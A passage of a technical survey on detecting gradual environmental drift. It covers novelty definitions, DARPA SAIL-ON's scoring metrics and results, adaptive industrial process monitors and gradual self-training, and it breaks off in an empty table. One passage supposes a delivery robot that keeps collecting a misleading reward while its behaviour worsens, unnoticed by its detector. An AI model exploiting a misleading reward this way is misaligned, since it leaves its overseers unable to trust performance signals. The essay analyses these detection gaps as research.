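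Suppose that CartPole episodes differ only in the sideways force, that dissimilarity is the difference in force, and that the threshold is 1. The force starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per episode, so each new episode lies only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour in the record. After 100 episodes the force is 10, as strong as the agent's push. The agent can then cancel the force or double it, but can no longer drive the cart the other way, so the pole can hardly be saved. Above 10, as Boult and colleagues point out, the pole falls whatever the agent does. None of these episodes was novel under the definition, although a direct jump from 0 to 10 would have been, at ten times the threshold.

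Their squared prediction error would make the drift even harder to detect. A small extra force changes the cart's next velocity in proportion to the force, so the squared error grows with the square of the force. The jump from 0 to 10 would score about 10,000 times as much as one step of 0.1, and all hundred steps together would score only a hundredth as much as the jump.

Admitting only non-novel states to the record would not help, because every step in the chain counts as non-novel. The drift also doesn't have to be extremely slow to go undetected. In an open world, new samples differ a good deal even when nothing has changed, so a usable threshold has to be loose, which allows larger steps.

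The argument does require intermediate stages. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift as gradual if the distributions at any two times $\nu$ apart, during the transition, differ by at most $\mu$:

$$D(t, t+\nu) \le \mu.$$

This is nearly the condition for the chain. If $\mu$ is no larger than the novelty threshold and the record gains an entry every $\nu$, drift that is gradual in this sense produces no novelty. When old and new situations alternate, which Webb and colleagues call probabilistic drift, individual states may not form such a chain.

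The definition seems to give the right answer, because in ordinary speech something is novel if it is unlike everything that came before, and a force of 10 is very like yesterday's 9.9. But a force that is "not novel" in this sense may still be far from the conditions in which people tested the agent.

### Freezing the record

The simplest fix is to stop adding to the record at deployment. The sideways force would then count as novel from episode 11, when it reaches 1.1, long before the pole becomes impossible to balance. For handwriting, Prijatelj and colleagues already use a fixed record, which consists of the training set and some indirect information from the validation data used to set the threshold. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) also defines novelty relative to training, as any element of the environment that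 was absent from the agent's training environments.

The drawback is that the alarm doesn't stop, because every episode from 11 onwards is novel, whether the force levels off at 2 or goes on to 10. The alarm would also stay on if the push strength drifted from 10 to 12 and stayed there, although the agent would balance the pole as well as ever. An operator who sees only the alarm can't tell these cases apart.

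*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a compromise in which the agent stops learning once training has converged and checks what happens against a fixed set of rules about the world. Several failed predictions in a row count as novelty, and the agent then starts updating its policy and rules again. This suits a single sudden change. In a world that keeps changing, the first alarm may come early, and the agent then keeps updating its rules to match the world for as long as learning stays on.

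### Comparing distributions

Even with a frozen record, comparing single states could miss the crowding on the delivery robot's route. Boult and colleagues allow for such cases. If the world state includes the probabilities of different items, a change in those probabilities can be a world novelty even when no new object appears.

But distributions can form a chain just as single states can, as the robot's monthly crowding data did. The detector in *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, has a similar weakness. It compares an agent's average pass rate in two consecutive windows of games. For one agent, the best setting was a window of 5 games and a threshold of 0.2. Ignoring chance variation, if that agent's true pass rate fell by 0.01 per game until it reached zero, the two averages would never differ by more than 0.05, well below the threshold.

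Longer windows increase the difference between neighbouring windows, so they can reveal slower drift. They also delay every alarm, and each window blends the conditions at its start with those at its end. Someone has to choose the window length without knowing how fast the world will change.

### Measuring from the start

A third option is to let the record keep growing but also track how far the world has moved since deployment. Webb and colleagues provide two measures for this. The *magnitude* of a drift is the distance between its first and last distributions, and its *path length* is the sum of the small distances along the way. For the CartPole force, which only rises, both are 10. Over a full cycle of seasons, the magnitude is zero because the weather returns to where it began, but the path length is positive.

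Measuring magnitude would catch the rising force without raising an alarm each time spring returns. But if the world keeps changing in one direction, the magnitude eventually passes any limit, and the alarm then stays on permanently, as it does with a frozen record. The distance may also stop growing as drift continues. Webb and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, in their case study. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it is 0.34 when the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.99 when they are six apart, so further drift barely increases it.

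Path length, by contrast, would grow even in an unchanging world, because it never decreases and distances estimated from limited data are seldom exactly zero. It also depends on a proper distance. Webb and colleagues prefer one that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Squared prediction error violates this inequality. If $n$ equal steps cover a total change $L$, the squared steps add up to $n(L/n)^2 = L^2/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

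A detector could instead monitor regret, which would rise as the sideways force grew. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to the related idea of monitoring for falling reward, because in a high-stakes setting the reward may fall too late for the agent to recover. Regret is also measured relative to the best available action. Once the force exceeds 10, even the best agent drops the pole, so regret is close to zero although every episode ends in failure. And if the loss is computed from a designed reward that has become misleading, regret can be low even when the agent is doing badly.

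### Langley's account of how environments change

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) starts from the ways a world can change. He describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it (including what other agents believe), the processes that alter them, and the constraints on what can happen. A change is a transformation of one of these. An underwater vehicle might meet stronger currents, which belong to the setting, or unfamiliar predators, which are structures. Near a volcanic vent, new chemical processes might degrade its batteries. Constraints include physical laws, social norms, and other agents' goals.

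This vocabulary can describe what changed, which a single dissimilarity score can't do. In CartPole, a stronger push alters an existing process, while a sideways force could be a new one, such as wind. SAIL-ON's hierarchy of novelties, which Doctor and colleagues list from objects to events, sorts changes similarly. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory built from a list of transformations must be incomplete, because the listed worlds and transformations form a closed world. They accept that such a theory can be consistent with theirs.

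Langley's problem statement, however, specifies "sudden, unannounced changes" that degrade performance. He assumes that the environment is reasonably stable afterwards and requires the agent to update its expertise faster than the environment changes. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) also specifies sudden changes and treats them as piecemeal, so that most of what the agent knows remains valid. A piecemeal change affects only part of the world at once, but it can still be abrupt.

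Langley mentions trajectories through the space of possible worlds, and slow drift would be one, such as a hundred transformations that each add 0.1 to a force. But slow drift fits less well with his proposed evaluation, which plots an agent's performance over time and marks the steps at which the experimenter introduces a novelty. Performance should drop after each mark and then recover. With the rising force, the experimenter would have to mark every episode, and no single drop would stand out.

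*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* has notation better suited to this, with a start point $d_s$, an end point $d_e$ and a width $d_e - d_s$ for each drift. An evaluator could then measure a detector's delay from the moment the force began to rise. But the framework covers only abrupt drift and the alternating kind of gradual drift, not incremental drift.

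## DARPA's SAIL-ON program and what its tests measured

SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, tested whether agents could notice and handle changes that their designers had not been told about. Later testbeds such as *NovPhy* score detectors in the same way, so the scoring criteria matter beyond the program.

DARPA announced SAIL-ON in February 2019 as a step towards AI that could work with people in military settings, where situations are fluid and often new (DARPA, 2019). The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. The definition does not require the change to be fast. A pavement that gets slightly more crowded each month eventually violates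 the assumption that people have room to step aside, so the definition covers the delivery robot's case, although the program's tests were narrower than the definition.

### Keeping the changes secret

The program ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams designing agents and six evaluating them, according to Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*. Ted Senator, who co-wrote the paper, was DARPA's program manager, so this is the organisers' own account. They explain that the people who built an agent had often tested it too, so the "unexpected" changes were ones they had thought of. SAIL-ON therefore separated the agent teams from the evaluation teams. Each evaluation team wrote a *novelty generator*, a program that alters a game or a stream of data, and showed the agent teams only a few examples of what it could do.

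Scheirer (2024), in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, gives another reason for the firewall. The range of possible novelties is unlimited, and any hint about which ones will appear narrows the search enormously. Secrecy also makes it hard for outside reviewers to check the results, since they aren't allowed to see the changes being tested.

The agents played Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom. Two other domains, image recognition and human activity recognition, tested perception. By the end of the program, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a military simulation. The table lists the final types, with chess examples from Holder and colleagues.

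| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | A player who captures a piece loses one too |
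| Environment | Conditions that affect everything | All pieces move forward a square every three turns |
| Goals | What other players want | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Happenings that nobody directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The list sorts changes by what they affect and leaves out how fast they happen. Several could easily be gradual. For instance, the opponent could take one second longer over each move with each new game. The pieces move forward over time, but the rule that moves them takes effect all at once.

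### One trial

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes the test procedure. An *instance* is one unit of the task, such as a game of Monopoly or a level of Angry Birds. The agent first trains on ordinary instances. A trial then begins with more ordinary instances, and at a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators switch to an altered world. The rest of the trial's instances come from that world. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues call the switch pressing the "Red Button" in *OpenMIND*, an account of one team's agent.

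After each instance, the agent reports a probability that the world has changed. A report above the agent's own threshold counts as an alarm. The agent can assume that the world changes only once in a trial, and it may learn as it plays, but the evaluators reset it before the next trial. For comparison, the same instances are played by a *baseline agent*, which plays well but has no means of handling novelty. In Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment, each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones, with 50 trials for each of 18 novelties.

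### How the metrics treat false alarms

Three metrics cover detection.

- *Correctly detected trials* (CDT) is the share of trials in which the agent raises at least one alarm after the change and none before it.
- *Detection delay* is the average number of altered instances that pass before the first alarm, counting only correctly detected trials.
- *False positives* (FP) is the share of trials with at least one alarm before the change.

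In symbols, if trial $t$ has $FP_t$ alarms before the change and $TP_t$ after it, then over a set of trials $T$

$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbb{I}[FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t > 0].$$

One early alarm thus spoils the whole trial, whatever the agent does afterwards. If a detector has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each instance, and 50 ordinary instances come before the change, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5 percent. CDT then can't exceed 60.5 percent, even if the detector never misses a change. With the conventional threshold of three standard deviations, a detector that checks one normally distributed reading per instance would still spoil about 13 percent of trials. To spoil fewer than 5 percent, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in a thousand instances.

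Pinto and colleagues chose this strict rule because an agent can score well on ordinary accuracy despite raising early alarms. One of their agents had an accuracy of 0.93 on a novelty even though it had raised a false alarm in 16 percent of the trials.

CDT also has a loophole, because a detector can score well by chance. Suppose a detector ignores the world and raises alarms at random on 2 percent of levels. In trials with 15 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones, it would stay silent through the ordinary levels 74 percent of the time. In 87 percent of those trials, it would then raise an alarm on at least one altered level, giving it a CDT of 64 percent. Only the false positives in the other 26 percent of trials would reveal that its alarms were random. Musliner and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent.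 False positives fell, but so did CDT.

The delay needs similar care because it excludes the trials an agent got wrong, so an agent that detects only a few obvious changes can look very quick.

### How the metrics measure reaction

Two ratios measure how well the agent copes. Let $P_\alpha$ be the performance of the agent under test and $P_\beta$ that of the baseline agent, each measured before (*pre*) or after (*post*) the change. *Novelty reaction performance* is

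$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}},$$

and *performance task improvement* is

$$\text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}.$$

If the baseline wins 60 percent of games before the change and 20 percent after it, while the tested agent wins 45 percent after it, NRP is 0.75 and PTI is 0.69. The agent does not match the baseline's win rate from before the change, but it does much better than the baseline does afterwards, because the baseline does not adapt. PTI is the fairer measure when a change makes the game harder for everybody, since NRP would then be low even for the best player. The evaluators also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the altered instances, and PTI for the first and last tenths, to separate immediate resilience from later learning.

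Both ratios depend on task performance, such as the game score or the share of games won. Using them assumes that this performance remains the right goal. Musliner and colleagues note that the novelties changed the domain but did not give the agent new goals. Like NovGrid, SAIL-ON therefore can't represent a reward that has become misleading.

### The Monopoly agent

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for one of the stronger agents. The agent played trials of 100 Monopoly games against three baseline players, and from some game onwards the evaluators changed the rules, prices or board. It looks only one move ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position from its property, the rents it expects to collect and pay, and its chance of completing a colour set. Rents, prices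 and dice odds are inputs to that formula, so the agent can update them when they change and keep playing without retraining.

This evaluation used an earlier scheme with three types of novelty. *Class* novelties add new kinds of property or action, *attribute* novelties change values such as rents, and *representation* novelties move properties around the board or between colour sets. The detection figures are the percentage of correctly detected trials.

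| Novelty | Detection: agent | Detection: best competitor | Games won: agent | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
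| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

Doctor and colleagues explain that the labels easy, medium and hard refer to how difficult a novelty is to accommodate, not how difficult it is to notice. That may be why detection performance has little relation to the labels.

The agent detected hard class novelties twice as often as its best competitor but won far fewer games. With hard representation novelties, it detected the change in only a third of trials but still won more games than on the ordinary board. It reads many of the board's current values directly from the game, so it can probably use a new layout without reporting the change. A low detection figure may also come from false alarms before the change, since the table doesn't separate those from misses.

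Pinto and colleagues found an even wider gap between detecting novelty and performing well after it. One Angry Birds agent correctly detected a certain novelty in 84 percent of trials, after about nine levels on average, but then scored nothing in the altered world.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* applied one novelty from each of the eight types to five kinds of physical task, including rolling, falling and sliding. The novelties included gravity that pointed upwards, a fan that blew across the screen, and a slingshot on the opposite side. The 47 human volunteers had little or no experience with the game.

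People correctly detected 96 percent of the changes, usually in the first altered level. Among the agents that had to detect changes unaided, the best two, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, each detected about 45 percent, after eight to ten levels. Pig Shooter, which shoots only at pigs, took about five levels but detected only 15 percent of the changes, which shows the problem with judging detectors by delay alone.

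The comparison favours people somewhat. They played one to four ordinary levels before the change, while the agents played up to 40 and so had many more chances to spoil a trial with a false alarm. A false alarm rate of 1 percent per level would spoil about 18 percent of the agents' trials but only 2 or 3 percent of the people's. This explains part of the gap, though surely not most of it.

By the end of the trials, people passed 84 percent of the altered levels. The best learning agents passed about 44 percent, even though the experimenters told them when the change occurred. With a magnetic ball, two of these agents did slightly better than people, after many more attempts. When gravity was reversed or the slingshot was moved, the agents passed almost no levels, because they relied on an aiming program they were given that assumed the old arrangement.

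The change people missed most often was a stronger updraught in levels that needed a single push. It was invisible until a bird flew through it, and players had to adjust their aim only a little. Players who missed it adapted as well as those who noticed it. But in some other tasks, players who took longer to notice a change also performed worse.

### The military test

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a domain in which an agent controls a simulated fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers. The agent scores 1 for success, 0.5 for turning back and 0 for failure. Possible novelties include towns that the jet must not fire on, a launcher that turns out to be a decoy, sensors that send false data, and launchers that stop defending the store and start hunting the jet.

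One novelty increases the missiles' range. After the agent has flown a set number of battles, the simulator raises the range to 50, 55 or 60 kilometres for the easy, medium and hard versions. Chadwick and colleagues planned to replace these fixed values with random ones drawn around the same averages. That would make the altered battles more varied, but the average range would still increase abruptly.

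They also consider a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent expects at most 50. They write that this is technically novel but would probably make no difference to the agent, and they chose not to concentrate on such cases. That choice is sensible for single changes, but if the range grew by one kilometre per battle, it would go from 50 to 60, the value in their hard version, after ten increases.

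### What the organisers learned

Holder and colleagues mainly concluded that how well agents reacted to novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents coped by adapting, and others because their methods had never relied on the details that changed. Detection also takes time and computing power that the agent could use for the task. Musliner and colleagues reached a similar view, noting that behaving a little randomly would have got an agent past some obstacles without any detection.

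The agents could also describe what kind of change had happened, but this did not significantly improve their adaptation. Scheirer argues that an agent needs such descriptions to sort harmless novelty from the kind that requires a response. The finding and the argument may be compatible, because each SAIL-ON trial contained one change, which left little to sort. Sorting would be more useful to a robot that works for years and meets many changes, most of them harmless.

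Interactive and perceptual tasks differed in the feedback available. A game-playing agent can experiment and gets a result after every action, while an image classifier has to ask someone for the correct label. The organisers found no reliable way to predict how difficult a task would be.

The lesson about detection holds for tasks with a score that reliably reflects how well the agent is doing. A Monopoly player that misses a rule change is unharmed if it keeps winning, and if it starts losing, it soon learns that something is wrong. The delivery robot's reward stayed high while its behaviour got worse, so it could not use the reward to notice a change that its detector had missed. Such an agent would do well on SAIL-ON's measure of reaction by collecting the misleading reward efficiently.

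### Why a slow ramp would not show up

DARPA's web page *SAIL-ON* lists "constantly changing conditions", such as fluctuating weather, among the reasons for the research, but the program's tests included no such conditions. Holder and colleagues define open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes and assign gradual change mainly to continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as data arrive. Pinto and colleagues define novelty as an abrupt change and contrast their trials with data streams that change gradually and repeatedly.

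The Monopoly, Angry Birds and military tests all introduced novelty at a single point, and Holder and colleagues describe this as the method for the whole program. None of these accounts documents a domain in which novelty arrived gradually.

A detector that re-fits can score very well under these conditions. Suppose it takes one normally distributed reading per game, with a standard deviation of 1, and raises an alarm if the reading differs from the average of the previous 20 games by more than 4. Over 50 ordinary games, false alarms spoil only about one trial in 200. If the mean then jumps by 5, the detector has about a 96 percent chance of raising an alarm within two games. Twenty games later, the average consists entirely of altered games and the alarms stop. This doesn't hurt the detector's scores, because CDT and delay depend only on the first alarm.

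If the mean instead rises by the same total of 5 over 100 games, it goes up by 0.05 per game, and the average of the last 20 games trails it by only about 0.5. The detector would raise an alarm during roughly 3 in 100 such ramps. A detector with the same threshold that still used the original mean would almost certainly raise an alarm before the ramp ended.

The ordinary instances in the trials come from the same distribution as the training data, so there is no harmless drift before the important change. A detector with a fixed reference would therefore also do well, and the trials don't favour detectors that re-fit. The trials also leave out slow harmful drift, so an engineer can't use a high score to choose between the two kinds.

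The strict rule on false alarms may encourage designers to make detectors less sensitive to slow change. A higher threshold protects CDT and misses few changes if every change is a large jump. But after a lasting shift of one standard deviation, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 standard deviations would cut a fixed detector's alarms from about 228 in 10,000 readings to fewer than 14.

Pinto and colleagues offer a stricter alternative, which counts a trial only if the agent keeps reporting the change until the end. A detector that stopped reporting the change after 20 games would fail. But because it is known in advance that only one change will occur, a designer could make the alarm stay on once triggered, and the detector would still miss the gradual change.

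### After the program

DARPA lists SAIL-ON as complete. Its page names no successor, and neither do Holder and colleagues, but they mention two related programs, Lifelong Learning Machines and Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning, in which agents learn over long periods or from one another.

Newer tests have largely kept a single switch from normal to novel conditions. *NovelGym* (2024), a testbed for agents that combine planning with learning, defines the impact of a novelty as the agent's performance before the change minus its performance immediately afterwards. If the change were gradual, this figure would be close to zero, no matter how badly the agent was performing by the end.

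The 2025 journal issue that Holder and colleagues introduce contains later work from three of the agent teams. One system, HYDRA, checks whether events match its predictions and, when they don't, searches for a change to its model that would explain the difference. Another, Coltrane, searches for the smallest change to its model of the game that explains its observations, and continues to improve as it plays. These repairs are a form of re-fitting, since the agent compares the next game with the repaired model instead of the one its designers tested.

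## Ways of re-fitting the reference and the false alarms they remove

Some harmless features never settle around a fixed average, so a fixed reference for them eventually stops being useful. Suppose the mean brightness of the delivery robot's camera images moves randomly up or down by a typical 0.05 standard deviations each second. The moves partly cancel, so the typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 3,600 steps, or one hour, it is $0.05 \times \sqrt{3600} = 3$ standard deviations, which equals the usual alarm threshold.

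Individual readings still vary around this moving mean with a standard deviation of 1. With a fixed reference, the chance of an alarm is 0.27 percent per reading at the start, about 6 percent after ten minutes and 34 percent after an hour. Doubling the threshold only delays these alarms, since the typical displacement reaches 6 after four hours. More training data doesn't prevent them either, because a feature that wanders like this eventually leaves any range it has covered before.

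Suppose the detector compares each reading with a running average, then re-fits the average by moving it 5 percent of the way towards that reading. The false alarm rate stays at about 0.34 percent however long the robot runs. The detector still reacts to sudden changes. If the brightness jumps by five standard deviations, the chance of an alarm on the first reading is about 97 percent. An engineer who expects only harmless wandering and sudden faults has little reason to keep a fixed reference.

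### Update rules and how fast they forget

A *growing reference* adds every new reading and discards none. Its average after $n$ readings is

$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - m_{n-1}}{n}.$$

Every reading has the same weight, $1/n$, so each new one moves the average less than the one before. This works well when the generator is fixed, but not for the brightness, which wanders. After an hour, the current mean would typically be 1.7 standard deviations from the average of all past readings, and the gap would still be growing.

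A *sliding window* keeps only the last $L$ readings. Each has weight $1/L$ until it drops out, and then it has no influence.

An *exponentially weighted average* forgets gradually. It follows the rule

$$m_t = (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1} + \lambda x_t,$$

so a reading that is $k$ steps old has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^k$. The running average in the brightness example used $\lambda = 0.05$, which means that a reading loses half its weight in about 14 steps and 99 percent of it in 90. The detector has to store only the current average, whereas a window has to store all $L$ readings.

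The table shows how far each average has moved towards the new level after a sudden, permanent change that follows 1,000 ordinary readings.

| Rule | After 10 readings | After 50 readings | After 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing reference | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Sliding window, $L = 50$ | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential average, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

The window and the exponential average both require someone to choose in advance how fast the reference should adapt. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed a window whose length adjusts automatically, so users don't have to guess how fast the world will change. Their method, ADWIN, works on any reading with a known range, such as a classifier's errors coded as 0 or 1.

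1. Add the newest reading to the window.
2. Consider every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If any cut shows a difference larger than a limit $\epsilon$, discard the oldest readings and check again.

For readings between 0 and 1, the limit is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

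where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the lengths of the two parts, $n$ is their sum, and $\delta$ controls how often the method cuts the window by mistake. Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on the rates of both false positives and false negatives.

ADWIN keeps every reading while the data look stable, then discards a long stretch of them at once. It does so sooner when the change is larger. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 ordinary readings in the window, it makes a cut about 80 new readings after the average jumps by 0.3, but needs about 2,400 after a jump of 0.1.

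The last method leaves the reference alone and resets the threshold. Wang, Kruger and Lennox (2003), in *Recursive partial least squares algorithms for monitoring complex industrial processes*, recalculate the threshold before each reading from the previous $L$ scores. If those scores have mean $\bar z$ and variance $v$, the new threshold is

$$z_{1-\alpha} = g\,\chi^2_{1-\alpha}(h), \qquad g = \frac{v}{2\bar z}, \qquad h = \frac{2\bar z^2}{v}.$$

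Here $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the engineer wants, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal variables. The formulas for $g$ and $h$ give it the same mean and variance as the recent scores. If all the recent scores double, the threshold doubles too, and the alarm rate stays the same. An alarm now means that a reading is further from the reference than recent readings were, which doesn't necessarily mean it is far from the reference.

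### Evidence from ageing factories

Process engineers have good reasons to treat much slow change as normal. *An adaptive DISSIM algorithm for statistical process monitoring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2008) lists ageing equipment, weakening catalysts, drifting sensors, and routine maintenance and cleaning. A plant can't shut down each time one of these changes a reading. *Fault detection for a via etch process using adaptive multivariate methods* (Spitzlsperger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005) describes false alarms from slow drift in an etching step of chip manufacture. *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection* (Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues, 2016) describes a false alarm rate that rises as a process ages normally.

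The standard tool in this field is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combinations that account for most of their variation. A PCA monitor typically calculates two scores. $T^2$ measures how extreme the combinations are. The squared prediction error measures how badly the combinations reproduce the original measurements, and it rises when the usual relationships between measurements break down.

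In *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2000) update the correlation matrix as new data arrive, without starting again from the full history. They then recalculate the components, how many to keep, and the alarm limits. They applied this method to rapid thermal annealing, a heat treatment used in making semiconductors. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the fixed PCA model raised an unacceptable number of false alarms, while the recursive version could eliminate them and still detect the events that engineers considered abnormal.

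In Wang and colleagues' own simulation, updating the model alone left too many false alarms. They generated 1,000 readings of four related variables and built the initial model from the first 200. The relationships between the variables never changed, but their levels drifted much as the brightness does in the robot example. With a fixed model, $T^2$ stayed above its limits for long stretches after about the 380th reading. Updating the model with Li and colleagues' method still produced false alarms between the 380th and 500th readings, and again around the 880th. When Wang and colleagues also reset the thresholds from the last 50 scores, fewer than 1 percent of readings passed the 99 percent limit and fewer than 5 percent passed the 95 percent limit, which is within the rates those limits are set to allow.

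In a second simulation, the levels were stable but one relationship changed. From the 500th reading, a coefficient that began at −0.05 rose by 0.005 per reading, which would take it to about 2.45 by the end. The fixed model soon raised alarms, while the adaptive one followed the increase. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because they had decided beforehand that the increase was normal. In a real plant, a relationship that reverses its sign and becomes many times stronger could equally be a fault.

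Their adaptive monitor detected three faults without raising false alarms in a simulated refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products: a 5 percent loss of air blower capacity, a reduced flow of catalyst, and a 5 percent loss of heat transfer in a furnace. It also detected a severe drop in the feed to a real distillation column. These are realistic tests of sudden faults, but none involved a fault that developed gradually over many window lengths.

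Zhao and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated changes that differed only in speed, declaring the slow one normal and the sudden one a fault. The monitor compares the distribution of recent data with a reference distribution. After an alarm, it rebuilds the reference with recent data included and checks again. If the alarm disappears, the monitor treats it as false and keeps the new reference, and if the alarm persists, engineers look for a fault. In the slow change, the mean of one input rose from 0 to 0.5 over 500 steps. The fixed reference led to alarms after about 200 steps, and re-fitting removed them. The monitor detected the sudden change, also from 0 to 0.5, soon after it occurred. The researchers acknowledge that a small, slow fault could enter the updated reference in the same way as normal drift.

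Wang and colleagues warn that a short window may adapt to abnormal behaviour, while a long one brings back false alarms. They suggest trying several window lengths on a second set of normal data and counting how often readings fall outside the limits. This test measures false alarms but not missed faults, because normal data contain no faults.

Re-fitting can also cause false alarms when old conditions return. A monitor that has adapted to winter may raise alarms in spring, even though it covered spring a year earlier. *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) addresses this problem in plants that switch often between operating conditions. Traditional monitors tend to forget earlier conditions as they learn new ones, so at each update the proposed method protects what the model has already learned.

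There are many methods but little evidence of how they perform over long periods. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, review anomaly detectors for machines that drift as they age and as their surroundings change. Research teams had demonstrated several on curated data or in short online studies under relatively constant conditions. Few machine learning tools of any kind had reached long-term use at accelerators, which Rajput and colleagues attribute to drift.

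### Following gradual change without new labels

Besides removing false alarms, re-fitting can sometimes keep a classifier accurate through a large change without anyone labelling new data. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies gradual self-training, which starts with a classifier trained on labelled examples. That classifier labels the next batch of unlabelled data, and these *pseudolabels* become the training data for a new classifier, which labels the following batch, and so on.

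One of their tests was to classify gender in portraits of American high school seniors. A classifier they trained on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98 percent accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75 percent accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Another test used handwritten digits that they rotated by up to 60 degrees. The table gives the accuracy on the final batch.

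| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final batch only | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 79% | 38% |
| Gradual self-training | 84% | 88% |

The third method also used the intermediate images but ignored their order. Most of the difference therefore came from following the change in sequence, at least for the digits.

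The theory behind the method assumes that a good classifier exists at every stage and that the share of examples in each class stays the same. It also assumes that each example moves less between batches than the *margin*, which is the gap that training is meant to leave between the classifier's boundary and the data. The new classifier also needs *regularisation*, meaning limits on its complexity. Without it, the old classifier already fits its own pseudolabels perfectly, so training need not change it, and accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 88 to 46 percent. Pseudolabels should also be definite answers, not probabilities.

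Even when these conditions hold, errors can build up. If the first classifier has loss $\alpha_0$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then with unlimited data the loss after $T$ steps is at most

$$\beta^{T+1}\alpha_0, \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R},$$

where $\rho$ is the size of each shift and $1/R$ is the margin. Since $\beta$ is at least 2, an initial loss of 1 percent allows a loss of 64 percent after only five steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss really does grow exponentially, although their experiments went much better than the bound. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later proved a better bound under more relaxed assumptions, in which the added error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

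The success of gradual self-training also depends on the kind of gradual change. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit test with intermediate batches that mixed upright digits with fully rotated ones, in steadily changing proportions. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5 percent accuracy, hardly better than training on the final batch alone. The method can follow incremental drift but fails when old and new situations alternate, because each new example is already far from the old ones.

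Crowding on the delivery robot's route would break another of the conditions. Suppose a classifier sorts moments on the pavement by whether hurrying is acceptable. As the street fills up, moments when it isn't acceptable become more common, so the class shares change. Ordinary moments may also cross from one class to the other without leaving a gap at the boundary. The theory doesn't guarantee that pseudolabels would stay correct in such a case.

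### How current detectors compare

Recent comparisons of drift detectors mostly concern classifiers that receive new labels. In 2026, Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods on artificial streams of 40,000 examples. Each stream contained three changes, either sudden or spread over 1,000 examples. When a method detected a change, the classifier retrained on recent data. They measured how well the classifier separated the two classes by AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

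| Method, with a decision tree as classifier | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
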